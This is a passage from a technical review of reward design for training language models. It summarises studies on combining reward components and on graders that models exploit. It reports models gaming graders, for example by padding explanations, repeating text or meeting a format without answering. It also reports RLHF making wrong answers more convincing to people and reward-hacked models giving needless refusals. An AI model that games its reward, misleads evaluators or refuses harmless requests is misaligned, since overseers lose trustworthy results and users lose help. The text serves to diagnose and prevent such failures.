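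Ye and colleagues withhold part of the reward when a caption is either too long or too short. Their model earns one score for how much of an image the caption covers and another for how many of its statements are correct, so it could gain by writing too much or too little. A third score, for clear and fluent language, counts only if the caption's length is within a chosen range around that of a reference caption. They preferred this to a penalty that grows steadily with the difference in length, which would pull captions towards the reference length before the model had explored alternatives.

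Ye and colleagues' comparison with CapRL-3B, a captioning model trained to make captions useful for answering questions, shows the danger of rewarding only one aspect. That training raised the starting model's score on a question-answering benchmark from 70.0 to 82.6, but the captions became three times as long, and the score in a comparison based on overall preference fell from −34.0 to −50.6. Ye and colleagues' own model, trained from the same starting model, scored 75.0 and −3.8. Its captions were less useful for answering questions than CapRL-3B's but more readable.

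### Correcting for correlated rewards

Components often overlap. A program can pass its tests only if it runs, so rewarding both running and passing partly rewards the same thing twice. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the variance of a sum depends on how its parts vary together. If two components tend to rise together, their total varies more, so GRPO divides by a larger standard deviation, which reduces the effect of the double counting. But components with large scales dominate the standard deviation, so an overlap between two small components barely changes it.

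Their method keeps GRPO's numerator and replaces the denominator:

$$A^{(i)} = \frac{S^{(i)} - \text{mean}(S)}{\sqrt{\sum_k \sum_l \rho_{kl}}}$$

Here $S$ is the weighted total and $\rho_{kl}$ is the correlation between components $k$ and $l$ within the group, which is 1 when $k = l$. The sum excludes any component that is the same for all rollouts. Adding two identical rewards doubles the numerator, but the correlations sum to 4, whose square root is 2, so the advantage is the same as for one of them.

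This also preserves small weights. When all four rollouts in the ThinkFL example miss the cause, only the route score varies, so the denominator is 1 and the advantages stay proportional to $\beta$. The table compares the three methods for that group and for the group where the ten-step search finds the cause. GDPO's values again omit the batch step.

| Path length | All miss: GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO | Ten-step search succeeds: GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
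|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1.30 | −0.26 | −0.07 | −0.68 | −0.84 | −0.16 |
| 5 | −0.56 | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.59 | −0.69 | −0.14 |
| 8 | +0.56 | +0.11 | +0.03 | −0.45 | −0.47 | −0.10 |
| 10 | +1.30 | +0.26 | +0.07 | +1.73 | +1.99 | +0.40 |

The ratios within each method can be compared between methods, but absolute sizes can't. Under GRPO, finding the cause is reinforced only 1.3 times as strongly as the longest failure. The ratio is about 8 under GDPO and 6 under CorrGRPO. Both methods therefore make failed groups much less influential, but neither changes the direction of the update. Longer failures still become more probable than shorter ones because the route score rewards the wrong thing, which no normalization can correct.

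Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of a Qwen coding model with seven rewards, including a chain of four for valid syntax, compiling, running and passing all tests. The table gives the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks.

| Model size | Untrained | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.8% | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 32.5% | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 41.9% | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
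| 7B | 47.6% | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

CorrGRPO came first at every model size, while GDPO differed from GRPO by more than 0.2 points only at the largest. Liu, Dong and colleagues had found a clearer advantage for GDPO on coding, with a different model and different rewards, so its benefit evidently depends on the task. Much of CorrGRPO's lead at 7B comes from one benchmark of 228 problems, where it solved 55 and GRPO solved 36. The results table gives single values without intervals, and some of the other gains are tiny, such as an increase from 63.4% to 67.6% on one tool-calling test, which is about three examples.

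When Hu and colleagues applied their denominator to the batch step of GDPO, the average fell from 48.9% to 48.2%. The two corrections overlap because GDPO has already put the components on a similar scale.

The formula can produce very large advantages when two components are perfect opposites. Suppose one rollout has the right answer and a route score of 0, and another has a wrong answer and a full route score with a weight of 0.2. Their totals are 1.0 and 0.2, each 0.4 from the mean. The correlation between the components is −1, so the sum under the square root is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. The published code adds one millionth under the square root to keep the denominator above zero, which gives advantages of +400 and −400. Hu and colleagues don't report such a case, and training programs often limit the size of an update. But opposite scores are quite possible in small groups with rewards of 0 or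 1, so a developer should set a higher minimum for the denominator.

### Mixing a ranking reward with an answer reward

Sometimes another program uses the ranked list. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a search model finds passages and a language model writes an answer from them. A developer can reward the search model for ranking relevant passages highly, for the quality of the final answer, or for both.

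In *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space* (October 2026), Liu, Liang and colleagues compared these options. Their search model turns questions and passages into vectors and retrieves the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. They trained only the part that handles questions, leaving the passage vectors and the answering model unchanged. The ranking reward was nDCG over the top ten passages, the answer reward was the word overlap (F1) between the generated and correct answers, and the mixture gave each a weight of one half. They trained on questions from two datasets and tested on seven.

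| Reward | Exactly correct answers | Answer F1 | Answer appears in top ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.30% | 40.76% | 55.87% |
| Ranking | 32.32% | 40.80% | 56.34% |
| Answer | 32.33% | 40.86% | 56.66% |
| Mixture | 32.96% | 41.10% | 56.38% |

The mixture produced the best answers, by 0.6 points in exact matches and 0.2 in F1. Nearly all of this lead comes from the five datasets that supplied no training questions. On those, the mixture reached 32.2% exact matches, while each single reward reached 31.4%, slightly less than the untrained model's 31.7%. On the two training datasets, the three rewards were within 0.2 points of one another. Each reward had only one run, so differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

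The ranking reward did not lead to the highest share of top-ten lists containing the answer. This can happen because that measure ignores the order of the passages, whereas nDCG is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top. nDCG also depends on which passages were labelled as relevant, and an unlabelled passage can contain the answer too.

This training method subtracts the average reward of the other samples from each sample's reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The weights of one half therefore apply to the raw scores, so the score that varies more between samples has more influence.

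A second experiment, repeated with three random seeds, gives firmer evidence about choosing a weight. Liu, Liang and colleagues combined nDCG with a pairwise score, which is the share of pairs of one relevant and one irrelevant passage that were in the right order. On a benchmark of difficult searches, nDCG alone led to a test score of 22.7. Adding the pairwise score with a weight of 0.5 raised this to 23.4, with improvements for all three seeds. A weight of 1 gave 22.6, about the same as without the pairwise score. The researchers suggest that the larger weight put too much emphasis on the order of passages far down the list, which doesn't affect the test score.

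## What experiments show about exploited graders

A grader's score is a proxy for how useful a list is, and training optimizes only the proxy. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if one policy can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward.

### When a higher reward can mean a worse list

Suppose a grader gives a reward of 1 whenever the true cause appears anywhere in the list, while the benefit to the engineer is the reciprocal of the true cause's rank. In the five-component outage, one policy answers "A, B". Another lists all five components, with the least likely first.

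| Policy | Proxy: hit anywhere | True reward: reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| E, D, C, B, A | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Moving from the first policy to the second raises the proxy by 0.30 and halves the benefit.

A developer might try to prevent this by allowing only lists sorted by probability. Both scores then rank the five possible lists, from "A" alone to all five components, in the same order. But a language model samples its outputs, so it can give different lists on different attempts. A policy that answers "A" half the time and names all five in order the other half has a hit rate of 0.75 and an expected reciprocal rank of 0.593. A policy that always answers "A, B" has 0.70 and 0.60. The mixed policy therefore scores higher on hit rate, the proxy, but lower on expected reciprocal rank, the true reward.

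Under the theorem of Skalse and colleagues, practically every proxy is hackable because policies can choose among lists at random. The expected reward of such a mixture is the weighted average of its parts, so two rewards that order a few lists identically can still disagree about mixtures of them. The only exceptions are a constant reward and a proxy that puts all policies in the same order as the true reward. Considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't remove the problem. But for any finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable pair of rewards that fits neither exception.

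The theorem doesn't establish how large the loss is or whether training will find it. In the mixture example, the loss is less than 0.01. The definition of hacking in *Correlated Proxies* instead requires the true reward to end up below its starting value. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that this definition applies only if the proxy correlates with the true reward for the starting policy. Without that condition, *Correlated Proxies* points out, training on the exact opposite of the true reward would count as hacking, although nobody would choose that as a reasonable proxy.

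Suppose the model starts by answering "A" alone, which has an expected reciprocal rank of 0.50. Listing all five components in any order maximises the hit-anywhere reward. Sorting them from most to least likely would raise the expected reciprocal rank to 0.685, and reversing that order would lower it to 0.30. The reward's definition doesn't determine which order training will produce, so finding out requires experiments.

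The direct evidence about ranked lists comes from the medical and pathology experiments described earlier, where models wrote hundreds of items, packed several answers into one item, or added rare diseases to every case. The training experiments in this section used similar rewards on tasks without ranked lists, so any conclusions about ranking are inferences.

### A task with an exact true reward

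Researchers can rarely compute the true reward of every output, but they can in the task that Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built for *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. A list of rules decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on ten features of the request, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains credentials. Each feature has only a few possible values, so a program can check all 124,416 possible requests. The model receives a request, the rules and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences.

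A good explanation cites the features that determined the decision and no others. The program finds every *minimal sufficient reason*, a set of features that fixes the decision whatever the other features are, but would not if any feature were removed from the set. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to at least one such reason. Recall is the largest share of any single reason's features that the explanation cites. The true reward is the F1 score of precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

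Arunkumar and colleagues then made seven kinds of faulty grader and trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against each for 150 steps. The exact grader also scored every rollout, but the training algorithm did not use its scores. In the table, "wrong preferences" is how often a grader scores the worse of two explanations higher, with ties counted as half. Where a cell has two values, they come from separate runs. Before training, the model's true reward was 0.731.

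| Grader | Fault | Wrong preferences | Reward late in training | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0% | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Judge | a language model identifies the cited features | 9% | 1.00 | 0.865 |
| Outdated rules | one rule is missing | 7% | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse features | similar features count as the same | 4% | 0.96, 0.98 | 0.844, 0.806 |
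| Random errors, 5% | misreads each feature with this probability | 8% | 0.81 | 0.821 |
| Random errors, 15% | same | 19% | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Random errors, 30% | same | 35% | 0.46 | 0.641 |
| Outcome only | checks only the stated decision | 45% | 1.00 | 0.714 |
| Recall only | ignores precision | 19% | 1.00 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | checks only whether the cited features fix the decision | 21% | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 |

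The model exploited the sufficiency and recall-only graders by padding its explanations with irrelevant features, which neither grader penalizes. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the two sufficiency runs, and from 6.1 to 7.4 with the recall-only grader. With the exact grader, it fell to about four. One late explanation cited eight features when only three mattered. The sufficiency grader gave it full marks, but its precision was 3/8, so its true reward was 0.55. The explanations' word count did not rise, so a word limit would have missed the padding.

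The recall-only grader is the most similar to a reward for having the right answer anywhere in a list, because both reward coverage and neither penalizes wrong entries.

The outcome-only grader failed for a different reason. The prompt already contained the decision, so nearly every explanation stated it correctly. All eight rollouts tied in 137 of 150 steps, so the model had almost nothing to learn from.

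Random errors did about as much damage as padding, but the training reward would have looked different to a developer. It was low with 15% or 30% errors, even lower than the true reward, but almost perfect with the two exploited graders. Someone comparing runs by their training reward would therefore have preferred the padded explanations to those from the exact grader.

The final scores come from 96 held-out cases, with standard errors of about 0.02. In the two sufficiency runs, the true reward fell by 0.064 and 0.092 from its starting value, or about 2.4 and 3.3 standard errors. In the recall-only run, it fell by only 1.5 standard errors. That model clearly did worse than one trained with the exact grader, but it may not have been worse than before training.

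The judge did no measurable harm in its single run, but it only identified the cited features, and a program then calculated the score. In OpenAI's second medical grader, the judge awarded the points itself, and the model learned to pad its answers. The single run therefore supports giving a judge a narrow task, but it is weaker evidence about letting one decide the whole reward.

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with different software, models and settings. The final true reward was lower than with the exact grader all ten times, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. But the gap was 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original experiment. They tested several explanations for the smaller gap, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, but none accounted for it.

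In these repetitions, a Phi model at first lost only 0.017 under the sufficiency grader, but it lost 0.087 after more initial training on example explanations. A model may need some skill before it can exploit a grader, so a harmless small pilot run with a weak model doesn't guarantee the same result with a stronger one.

A proposed formula for the damage multiplies a grader's rate of wrong preferences by the share of training steps that carry a signal, with a steeper slope for graders that overrate explanations than for those that underrate them. In the first 13 runs, the slope for overrating was 2.3 times as steep. The second implementation gave a ratio of 3.2, but with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, and both slopes were less than a third as large as in the first runs. The evidence supports treating graders that overrate explanations as the bigger risk, but not using the formula to predict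 the size of the damage.

These results come from models of up to 4 billion parameters and unordered sets of features. A grader that ignores the order of a list may encourage the same padding, but the experiment can't show how a score that discounts lower ranks would affect the padding.

### When more components help

A natural response to a loophole is to have the grader check more things. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, using image-reading Qwen models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer harmless questions about an image and refuse dangerous ones.

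The *outcome-only* reward depends mainly on whether the model refuses. For a dangerous question, refusing earns 3 points and answering loses 3. For a harmless question, answering earns 1.5 points and refusing loses 1.5. The *answer-aware* reward reduces these amounts and adds credit for using words from a reference answer. The *evidence-aware* reward also gives credit for naming things visible in the image, and deducts points for words found in neither the reference answer nor a list of visible things.

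A much larger model then labeled the outputs that showed reward hacking, such as needless refusals and generic answers. The table gives the share of outputs with this label on 320 questions that were either clearly harmless or clearly dangerous.

| Model size | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
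| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The judge scored each output from 0 to 10 and compared it with the output of the same model before reinforcement learning. The outcome-only reward lowered the average score by 0.98 points for the smallest model and 0.64 for the largest. The answer-aware reward raised the average at every size, though by only 0.01 points for the 8B model. The 32B model with the answer-aware reward was the best combination, but 26.4% of its outputs still scored lower than before training.

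Yao and colleagues attribute the outcome-only reward's failures to its asymmetry. Refusing a dangerous question scores 6 points more than answering it, while answering a harmless one scores only 3 points more than refusing. But standard GRPO largely cancels this difference, just as it would cancel a multiplier on severe outages.

The reward's length penalty, which deducts 0.01 per word, may matter more. When all eight rollouts answer a harmless question, the outcome-only reward scores good and poor answers the same, so the length penalty can determine most of the update. Shorter and emptier answers then become more probable. The answer-aware reward distinguishes the rollouts by content, which is consistent with the improvement, but nobody tested this explanation by removing the length penalty.

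The outcome-only reward was wrong for questions of uncertain risk. It gave 2.0 for refusing and 0.5 for answering, whatever the image showed, so a model that refused these questions was doing exactly what the reward encouraged. When Yao and colleagues added such questions to the training and test data, the 2B model's hacking rate rose from 42.6% to 48.1%.

Adding the evidence component raised the hacking rate by 2.2 to 3.4 points. Each increase is about one standard error or less if the two sets of outputs are treated as independent, so the main evidence of harm is that the rate rose at all four sizes.

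The formula does contain a loophole. Suppose an answer has ten content words, four of them unsupported, for a weighted deduction of 0.64. Adding ten words for objects visible in the image, from a list of 19, halves the deduction to 0.32 because the formula divides by the number of content words. The added words also earn 0.54 in evidence credit and incur a length penalty of 0.10. The net gain is 0.76, although the four unsupported words are still there. ThinkFL's penalty for unsupported suspects has the same weakness, and a grader that counts service names in an explanation would have the same problem as evidence credit.

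Yao and colleagues also tested a judge model that checks whether the answer's claims are grounded in the image. On questions about charts, adding this judge lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that evidence rewards help only if the check is reliable. This is plausible, but they used the keyword check and the judge on different tasks, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reliability. They also used the same model as the judge in training and evaluation, so the trained model could have learned to produce answers which that judge scores highly.

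Their claim that training "actively creates" failures should also be treated cautiously. They found that the hacking rate was often higher among outputs whose reward had risen than among all outputs, but this doesn't show whether the model's earlier output for the same question had already failed. The fall in average quality under the outcome-only reward is better evidence for the claim.

A final test compared algorithms under a deliberately absurd reward, which gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence, regardless of the question. The hacking rate was 48% to 53% with GRPO and 67% to 68% with RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be exploitable. But a model that fully learned to maximize this reward would refuse every question, so the lower rate may only mean that GRPO learned more slowly, which would be a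 disadvantage with a good reward.

### Meeting a constraint without answering

A model can easily pass a format check without solving the task. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) studied this using requests with an added constraint, such as including exactly five numbers. A program can check whether a reply meets the constraint, but not how good the answer is. Asked for an explanation with exactly five numbers, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed. Three judge models gave this reply an average of 2.00 out of 10, compared with 9.33 for the same model's answer without the constraint.

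To diagnose hacking, Yoon and colleagues measured how often a model met the constraints and, separately, how well it answered the underlying request. They used GRPO to train five versions of small models, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the two measures diverged.

| Training | Constraint satisfaction | Answer quality, 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 4.51 |
| Reward for constraints only | 44.9% | 2.96 |
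| With their correction | 34.6% | 4.59 |

Some loss of quality may be unavoidable, since a constraint can make a good answer harder to write. But quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts where the model had already met the constraints before training, so those answers did not have to get worse to pass the check.

The correction starts from Bayes' rule. For a request $x$, constraints $c$ and a response $y$,

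$$p(y \mid x, c) \propto p(c \mid x, y)\; p(y \mid x)$$

A good response should therefore meet the constraints and be a likely response to the request alone. The constraint reward measures only the first factor. To estimate the second, Yoon and colleagues give the untrained model the request without its constraints and compute the average log-probability, $\ell$, that it assigns to the response's tokens.

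Simply rewarding a high probability created another loophole. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned to repeat itself. Its responses grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Quality had fallen only to 2.16 with the constraint reward alone.

The method they propose, CALIF, rewards a range of probabilities instead. Before training, the model answers each prompt once with the constraints and once without them. The average log-probabilities of these two answers, $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$, become the lower and upper limits. If $v$ is the share of constraints met, the reward is

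$$r = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + \alpha\,\mathbf{1}[v > 0] & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

with $\alpha = 0.1$. With all constraints met, a response earns 1.1 inside the range, 1 below it and 0 above it. (If the lower limit turns out to be higher than the upper one, there is no bonus.)

Both limits are necessary. The 1.7B model's quality fell to 2.16 without the lower limit and to 3.51 without the upper one. Using a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model instead kept quality at 3.98 but raised constraint satisfaction by less than one point, compared with 6.6 points for CALIF.

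The size of the bonus made little difference to quality when Yoon and colleagues varied $\alpha$ from 0.001 to 1. Standard GRPO may be part of the reason, since it removes the scale of the bonus whenever the rollouts' rewards differ only in the bonus.

CALIF gives up more than half of the improvement in constraint satisfaction to preserve quality. But its gains carry over to three benchmarks that use written criteria, where CALIF beat the untrained models on 40 of 45 comparisons, while the constraint-only reward did so on 14.

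For ranked lists, the diagnosis is more useful than the correction because it lets a developer check whether better formatting comes with worse answers. CALIF's correction assumes that the starting model already answers the request well. A small model that usually blames the wrong component would give high probability to familiar mistakes, so keeping it close to its typical outputs could discourage correct but unfamiliar answers.

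### A disputed result about misleading people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model to imitate human ratings and then uses its scores to train a policy. In their main experiment, a Llama 2 model answered two-choice questions about stories of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct.

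Training with a reward model based on general chat preferences raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 9.4 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 46.7% of its answers before and 70.2% after. Wen and colleagues also found that evaluators wrongly accepted computer programs more often after training. They presented these results as an unintended effect of a standard training procedure.

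*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) re-analyses the experiment and disputes that description. The training code cut the stories to fewer than 500 tokens, and GPT-4o classified 86% to 88% of the resulting examples as lacking the information needed to answer. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the story. The policy usually couldn't determine the right answer and the reward model couldn't verify it, but a persuasive argument could still earn a high reward. In the rerun, trained models chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

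The re-analysis then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, so there was no sign of hacking. In the original experiment, accuracy had stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing.

However, a further test in the re-analysis weakens its summary's claim that missing story information was the whole cause of the hacking. The test removed that information again while keeping the new model and the other changes. Accuracy stayed close to guessing but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing information evidently stopped the model from learning the task, but it can't be the whole cause of the hacking, which did not return. The switch of model or the added reasoning may have prevented it, but no test separated the two.

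According to ICLR Blogposts, the original team considered limited information part of a realistic design because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the whole story either. But those judges had other aids for checking an argument, and the paper did not mention the truncation.

The re-analysis covered only one of the three training settings and did not repeat the study with people, so the finding that evaluators accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers still stands. But it is now doubtful whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect when the policy and the reward model have enough information. The programming experiment has a similar but smaller problem, since about a third of its prompts were cut short. Its reward also required a program to pass only the two simplest tests, so incorrect programs could earn full marks.

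A position score avoids this failure because the grader has the confirmed answer. But a judge that scores a diagnostic explanation without seeing the system's records could reward a persuasive account of the wrong fault, just as the reward model could prefer a persuasive argument about a story it had never seen.

### Whether exploitation spreads

To test whether padding carried over to new material, Arunkumar and colleagues gave their trained models 80 requests governed by five real access policies that none of the models had seen. The model trained with the sufficiency grader still cited nearly every feature. Its recall was 0.965, compared with 0.800 for the model before any training, and its precision was 0.702.

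Its F1 score was still the highest of the six models compared, at 0.779. The differences between models were within the uncertainty, but the score did not reveal the padding. For a ranked list, switching to a second metric may also fail to reveal padding if that metric, too, gives more credit for coverage than it deducts for wrong entries. Reporting the number of wrong entries separately would show the padding.

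A more serious possibility is that a model that learns to exploit a grader also starts to misbehave in ways no grader rewarded. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), cited by Yoon and colleagues, claim this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. The transfer test by Arunkumar and colleagues is much narrower. They found the same habit on a similar task but did not look for deception, sabotage or other new behaviour, so their test can't show whether a model that learns to pad its lists would become less trustworthy in other work.

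## Testing a grader before and during training

A developer can find many loopholes without training a model by writing pairs of outputs, deciding which output in each pair should win, and then running the grader on both. The decision has to come before the scores, because it is easy to justify a score after seeing it. OpenAI recommends a similar check for judges, to confirm that they give a higher score to the answer experts prefer.

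### A test set for ranked lists

The tests below use the five-component outage, with A as the true cause. In every row but the last, both outputs have the same six-step path, which reaches A at step 5 and contains every suspect.

| Test | First output | Second output | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | A, B, C, D, E | B, A, C, D, E | first scores higher; repeat for each further place |
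| Missing answer | B, C, D, E, A | B, C, D, E | first scores higher |
| Empty list | B, C, D, E, A | no entries | first scores higher |
| Every candidate | A, B | A, B, C, D, E | second scores no higher |
| Duplicates | A, B | A, B, B | first scores higher |
| Paraphrase | A | A under another accepted name | equal scores |
| Malformed list | A, B | the same names in broken formatting | first scores higher |
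| Long path | B, A after six steps that reach A | B, C after ten steps that never reach A | first scores higher |

If the path stays the same, scores should fall steadily as A moves from first place to last, and fall again when A is missing. The developer has to decide whether an empty list should score higher than a list of wrong suspects. Wrong suspects waste an engineer's time, but a high score for an empty list teaches the model to name no suspects. If one right suspect earns 1, one wrong suspect earns 0 and an empty list earns 0.3, naming one suspect scores higher on average than an empty list only when that suspect has more than a 30% chance of being right.

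Some tests need more than one label. If E happens to be the cause, the grader should score "E, D, C, B, A" above "A, B, C, D, E", even though the evidence favors the second list. The developer can instead grade both lists against each of the five possible causes and average the scores, weighted by each cause's probability. Under ThinkFL's linear score, "A, B, C, D, E" then averages 0.90 and "E, D, C, B, A" averages 0.70.

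Malformed outputs can also crash the grader. OpenAI's platform gives an output a score of 0 if the grading program fails or returns an invalid number. This is safe only if 0 is the lowest possible score. Hua and colleagues' reward goes below 0 for format errors, and a model trained with a reward like that could gain by crashing the grader.

Arunkumar and colleagues audited their graders before training. For 60 requests, they generated explanations that ranged from exact to incomplete, padded or entirely irrelevant. They compared the explanations in pairs to measure how often each grader preferred the worse one, and recorded whether the grader overrated or underrated explanations on average.

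The same count works for position scores if each tie counts as half an error. A set of 13 lists, one with the true cause at each position from 1 to 12 and one without it, gives 78 pairs. Reciprocal rank orders every pair correctly. ThinkFL's printed recall formula makes 3.5 errors (4%), hit@5 makes 19 (24%) and hit@1 makes 33 (42%). These percentages weight all pairs equally, so the developer should also check which pairs fail.

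An audit can't reveal an error that the test set shares with the grader. When Arunkumar and colleagues removed one important rule from an access policy, 10% of all decisions changed. Someone who wrote the tests from the same incomplete policy would have seen no problem.

### Three tests on ThinkFL's total score

ThinkFL's total score is $S = R + 0.2P - 0.2H$, where $R$ scores the position of the cause, $P$ scores the path and $H$ measures unsupported or repeated suspects. Zhang and colleagues do not specify some constants, so the table uses assumed values of 2 for the path tolerance, 1 for the duplicate coefficient and 0.1 for the recall score of a missing answer.

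| Test | Output | $R$ | $P$ | $H$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | A first | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| | A tenth | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| | A eleventh | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.20 |
| | A missing from the list | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Duplicates | A, B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| | A, B, B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| | A, B, B, C, D, E | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.17 | 1.17 |
| Long path | A second, six steps, reached at step 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
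| | A tenth, six steps, reached at step 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 |
| | A missing, ten steps, never reached | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.30 |

The position test passes for the first ten places and then fails, because omitting A earns more than ranking it eleventh. Testing only lists of five suspects would not have revealed this. A developer should test values on both sides of every constant in a formula, which in this case means including lists of 10, 11 and 12 suspects.

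The duplicate test passes on its own, but adding three more suspects recovers half the penalty. The long-path test passes when A is ranked second and fails when A is ranked tenth. Each flaw appears only when two features of an output vary together, so the test set should include such combinations.

$H$ also gives zero divided by zero for an empty list, because it divides by the list's length. The result then depends on how the programmer handled that case.

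### What to record during training

A test set contains only the exploits that someone thought of, so the developer also has to watch the training run. The log should include the average score for each reward component, the number of entries per list, the number of distinct entries after merging synonyms, and the share of groups in which all ranking scores tie. It should also include a measure on held-out cases that never influences the reward, such as expert judgment.

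| Pattern | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Reward rises, held-out measure stays flat or falls | exploitation, or overfitting if the reward rises only on training cases |
| Lists grow, number of distinct entries does not | repetition |
| Distinct entries increase, rank of the cause does not improve | padding |
| Path score rises, recall score does not | the model is exploiting the path score |
| Reward stays low, most groups tie | failed learning: the cases are too hard or the rollouts too similar |
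| Reward is near its maximum, most groups tie | the grader is too easy to satisfy |
| Reward falls | failed learning: unsuitable settings or harder cases |

Counting entries can give an early warning. In Arunkumar and colleagues' runs with the sufficiency grader, which ignores irrelevant features, the number of cited features rose above that of all other runs within the first third of training. Some ties are normal. Even with the exact grader, ties left one run without a training signal in 11 of its 150 steps, compared with 137 for the outcome-only grader.

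The second stage of ThinkFL's training shows why each reward component needs its own curve. After about 300 steps, the recall score had fallen back to its starting value of 0.35, while the diversity score had risen from 0.3 to about 0.5. With weights of 0.6 for recall and 0.4 for diversity, the total would have risen from 0.33 to 0.41, even though the model was no better at finding the cause.

Training logs can't replace the held-out measure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the information available during training is in general insufficient to detect wrong answers that the grader accepts. If 60% of outputs earn the reward, the log looks the same whether none of those outputs are wrong or a third are, so someone has to check a sample of them by other means. If 5% of the accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least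 one of them.

### Comparing a judge with experts

OpenAI advises developers who use a judge to also have experts score the same model. A model that has hacked the judge gets high scores from the judge and low ones from the experts. Tracking the gap between their scores during training is more informative than measuring it once, because experts may simply be stricter. If the judge's average rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while the experts' average stays at 0.50, the gap has grown from 0.10 to 0.30, and the judge is probably rewarding something that experts don't value.

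This comparison works only if the experts agree. OpenAI recommends checking this before training by giving experts the same information as the model and having them work independently. If they reach different answers, the task may be too ambiguous to train on. For a ranked list, two experts might agree on the cause but disagree about which other possible causes belong on the list, so the developer should check for agreement on both.

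The judge's consistency also matters. If its scores for the same list varied by 0.1 between runs, and the rewards for neighbouring places differed by 0.1, the variation would often reverse their order.

### Smooth scores and partial credit

OpenAI prefers scores that change gradually as answers improve over pass/fail scores. A position score always moves in steps, but more steps mean fewer tied groups. Suppose each rollout has a 10% chance of ranking the cause first, a 30% chance of ranking it second and a 60% chance of omitting it. With four independent rollouts per group, 66% of groups tie if only first place earns a reward, compared with 14% if second place earns partial credit.

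A model can exploit partial credit when it can earn it without using the evidence. Suppose A is the cause in 50% of training cases, B in 20%, C in 15%, D in 10% and E in 5%. A model that always answers "A, B, C, D, E" earns 0.50 under hit@1, 0.685 under reciprocal rank and 0.90 under the linear score. Under the linear score, investigating the cases could add at most 0.10. A developer should therefore grade a constant list before training and compare later rewards with its score.

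OpenAI suggests balancing the data or giving rare labels more weight when one label dominates. This reduces the reward for giving the same list every time, but it also distorts what the model learns about how common each label is. If A causes half of all outages, it belongs near the top when the evidence is weak.

OpenAI's medical experiment shows how much of a score can come from partial credit. Its first grader mostly measured how closely an answer's spelling matched the correct answer's. In one run on the 100 training cases, o4-mini averaged 0.57 before training, although only 16 answers earned full marks. The other 84 averaged 0.49 and contributed 72% of the total. Some were correct but spelled differently, while others were wrong but resembled the right answer.

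A developer can separate credit for correctness from credit for resemblance by pairing each answer with the ground truth of an unrelated case and running the grader again. Almost all of these answers are wrong for their new cases, so their average score shows how much credit the grader gives for resemblance alone.

### Planting loopholes on purpose

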